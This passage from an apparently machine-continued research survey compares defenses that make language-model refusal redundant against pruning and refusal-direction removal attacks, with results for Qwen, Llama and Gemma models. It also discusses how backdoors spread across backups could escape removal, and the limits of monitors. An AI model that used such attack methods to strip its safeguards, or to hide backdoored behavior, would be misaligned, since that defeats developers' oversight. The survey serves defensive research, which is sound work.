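| 100 units, ten along each of ten directions | 90% | 90% |

Unit dropout never removes a whole direction, so it favors the first arrangement as much as the third. For the same reason, refusal that survives a pruning test could still fail if its direction were removed.

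Distributed Safety Alignment did little to protect Qwen2.5-7B against removal of the refusal direction. After the removal, the original model gave 299 harmful responses out of 313 and the defended model gave 289, though the defended model had given only 9 after losing 3,700 units. The defense worked much better on Llama-3.2-3B, where harmful responses fell from 133 to 17, although ordinary safety training had already reduced them to 55. The same training may have created new refusal directions in Llama but only new refusal units in Qwen. Or Llama may have depended less on one direction to begin with, as its lower starting figure suggests.

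The unit-level defenses do better against an attacker who keeps pruning. In the defended Qwen model, Xie and colleagues repeatedly found the units that had become most important and removed those as well. Harmful responses rose from 9 to 38 after they had removed 7,401 units, and to 39 after 10,191. They had to remove 8,004 units to weaken refusal as much as removing 183 did in the original model. Even beyond that point, harmful responses stayed low, so refusal had weakened but not collapsed.

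Gao and colleagues ran five rounds of pruning and got 9 percent harmful responses, compared with 83 percent without the defense. Mask2Shield also worked against an attack that selects units by a different rule. On one set of prompts, that attack's success rate averaged 96 percent on the original models but was at most 6 percent on the four defended ones. In a defended Llama-3.2-1B, removing the top 5 percent of units gave 18 harmful responses, and about a third of all outputs were no longer valid text. Removing 10 percent left no valid text at all, so the model stopped writing coherently before it stopped refusing, which is what a defender would want.

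### Training with directions removed

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) presents DeepRefusal, a defense that does something similar to dropout on the refusal direction. During fine-tuning, it removes the direction at random layers and tokens and trains the model to refuse anyway. DeepRefusal calculates the direction once, before training, because attempts to update it during training were unstable.

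Coalson and Hong update the refusal direction in each of ten training rounds. They find a direction whose removal disables refusal, then train the model to refuse with that direction and all the earlier ones removed. With all ten directions removed, a Llama-3-8B trained this way gave harmful answers to only 1 percent of prompts. The figure was 97 percent for a variant trained with only the newest direction removed in each round. That variant had also learned several directions that could each trigger refusals when added, so a direction that can cause refusal isn't necessarily an independent backup.

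The model had trained with these directions removed, which makes the 1 percent result less impressive. Only the first five directions were clearly active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions can't find.

A fairer test is to search the finished model for a new refusal direction and remove it. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after this removal, averaged over two ways of finding the direction. The two adversarial methods train a model to resist deliberately harmful changes, either to its hidden activations (latent) or to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens.

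| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 52.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.0 | 37.5 | 46.8 | 0.3 |
| Embedding adversarial training | 1.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.8 | 26.8 | 11.0 | 7.8 |
| Ten rounds of direction removal | 0.8 | 8.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The ten-round method had the lowest average, 2.5 percent, but one new direction still raised harmful answers in its Llama-3-8B model to 17 percent. Embedding adversarial training did slightly better on that model without targeting any direction, but the model then answered only 18 percent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 92 percent after the ten-round method. A model that refuses almost anything suspicious can do well on this test without storing refusal redundantly.

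Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't require redundant directions either. Averaged over five models and six attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 1.6 percent of the time against the ten-round method and 2.1 percent against latent adversarial training, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Yet latent adversarial training left refusal heavily dependent on one direction in two of the four models in the table. The ten-round method's clearer advantage is that it answered more harmless requests, including 79.6 percent of the lookalike prompts, compared with 61.2 percent for latent adversarial training.

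### What latent adversarial training does to refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested whether noise in the hidden layers of Llama-2-7B spreads refusal over more directions. They split the differences between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variance each explained.

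| Version of Llama-2-7B | First component | Second component | Refusals after removing the model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 20% |
| Embedding adversarial training | 44% | 5% | 38% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 17% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated the differences further. The first two components explained about 74 percent of the variance, compared with 54 percent in the original model. After the refusal direction was removed, the model refused 17 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the original, so there was no sign that the stronger second component served as a backup. The confidence intervals overlap, so this difference doesn't establish that the model became more vulnerable. The direction taken from this model was also the most effective one to remove from all three versions, so the training seems to have produced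 a cleaner refusal direction instead of several.

Coalson and Hong's results for the same base model look much better, with only 5 percent harmful answers after removal. However, the two papers used different versions of the method. Coalson and Hong tested one that searches for changes that produce particular harmful responses, while Abbas and colleagues used an earlier version without such targets. Abbas and colleagues also counted refusals rather than harmful answers, and a reply can be neither. Knowing that a model underwent "latent adversarial training" is therefore not enough to predict the geometry of refusal. Even one version has inconsistent effects, with results ranging from 0.3 to 46.8 percent across models.

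### Redundancy would protect unwanted behavior too

The same methods could spread a hidden harmful behavior, such as a backdoor, across many units if the training examples rewarded that behavior instead of refusal. A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. If one small set of units produced it, researchers could remove it once they found that set, but if other sets served as backups, they would have to find them all.

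Suppose a search finds each copy with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If there is only one copy, the search finds it 80 percent of the time. It finds every copy 33 percent of the time if there are five, and 11 percent of the time if there are ten. Researchers might also dismiss the first copies they found, because removing one would change nothing while the others still worked.

The increase from 183 to 8,004 units in the pruning results for refusal shows how hard it could be to remove an unwanted behavior. The defended Llama-3.2-1B lost the ability to write before it stopped refusing, so pruning would have been useless for removing refusal. Behaviors learned in different ways may not be equally persistent, but the mechanism is the same for wanted and unwanted behaviors.

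Unlearning faces a similar problem, since it may miss some copies of a fact, and the model could then still use the fact on untested prompts. In results from earlier sections, one editing method worked better on a BERT model trained without dropout, and rounding the weights restored knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove. Both results are consistent with missed copies but don't establish that explanation, because neither experiment counted copies.

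When redundancy takes the form of a copy code, a monitor that reads activations can detect an unwanted behavior in more places. However, redundancy also makes it harder to show which components cause the behavior and to remove them all. A team might therefore detect a backdoor easily and still be unable to remove it.

Training against a behavior may make it unnecessary to find the components that produce it. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier work by Casper and colleagues, who found that latent adversarial training makes models more robust to backdoors (trojans). The method doesn't need examples of the trigger or a map of the circuit. It may remove every copy of a behavior or only suppress the strongest, and a test on the usual trigger might not be enough to tell which.

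Developers can limit the side effects by choosing which examples to disturb the model on. Attention Head-level Dropout and Mask2Shield disturb it only on safety examples. Distributed Safety Alignment also silences and drops units on ordinary examples, so it may make other behavior more redundant as well. If the model refuses the wrong things, making refusal redundant would make that mistake harder for developers to correct.

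### Larger models and other safety behavior

These experiments used open models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. The results don't show a consistent trend with size. With Mask2Shield, harmful responses after pruning rose from 2 of 313 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 44 in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Phi-4, which is about as large, gave only 1. With Distributed Safety Alignment, the four Qwen models gave 30, 10, 9 and 18, from smallest to largest.

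Theory also gives no clear prediction for very large models. Widening a network weakens dropout's pressure to spread a feature only if that feature already uses many units. If refusal in a very large model still depended on a few units, training with dropout should push it to spread across more. A large model may also have more spare capacity for backups, both wanted and unwanted.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are another gap. Coalson and Hong tested none and warn that such models may refuse through nonlinear mechanisms. Ying and colleagues tested one, with 1.5 billion parameters, and got 36 harmful responses after pruning, compared with 270 for SafeNeuron. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to recover a refusal that one step missed, or to abandon a refusal it had already reached.

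The methods also require the original model to have some safety behavior. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images, responded harmfully to 283 of 313 unsafe images before pruning. Distributed Safety Alignment reduced this to 182. After pruning, however, the defended model responded harmfully to 231, only slightly fewer than the undefended model's 243. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well the original model was aligned.

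Refusal is unusually easy to train in this way. It has a standard form, a single reply is usually enough to judge it, and harmful prompts are plentiful. Honesty, or staying within authorized limits on a long task, depends on the situation and may draw on much of what the model knows. Such behavior might already be spread over many components, or it might fail whenever a single step fails, such as recognizing that a limit applies. Silencing the units that matter on a few thousand examples during training would create backups for those examples, but the backups might not work in other situations.

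These tests also cover a limited range of attacks. Ying and colleagues exclude attackers who retrain the model, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* confirms that fine-tuning is very effective at disabling refusal. Backups protect against the loss of components, but further training can change the original and its backups together. In open models, redundancy can therefore make refusal harder to remove without making it permanent. If a company keeps the weights private, users can't prune units or remove directions, so the practical test is how well the model resists prompts.
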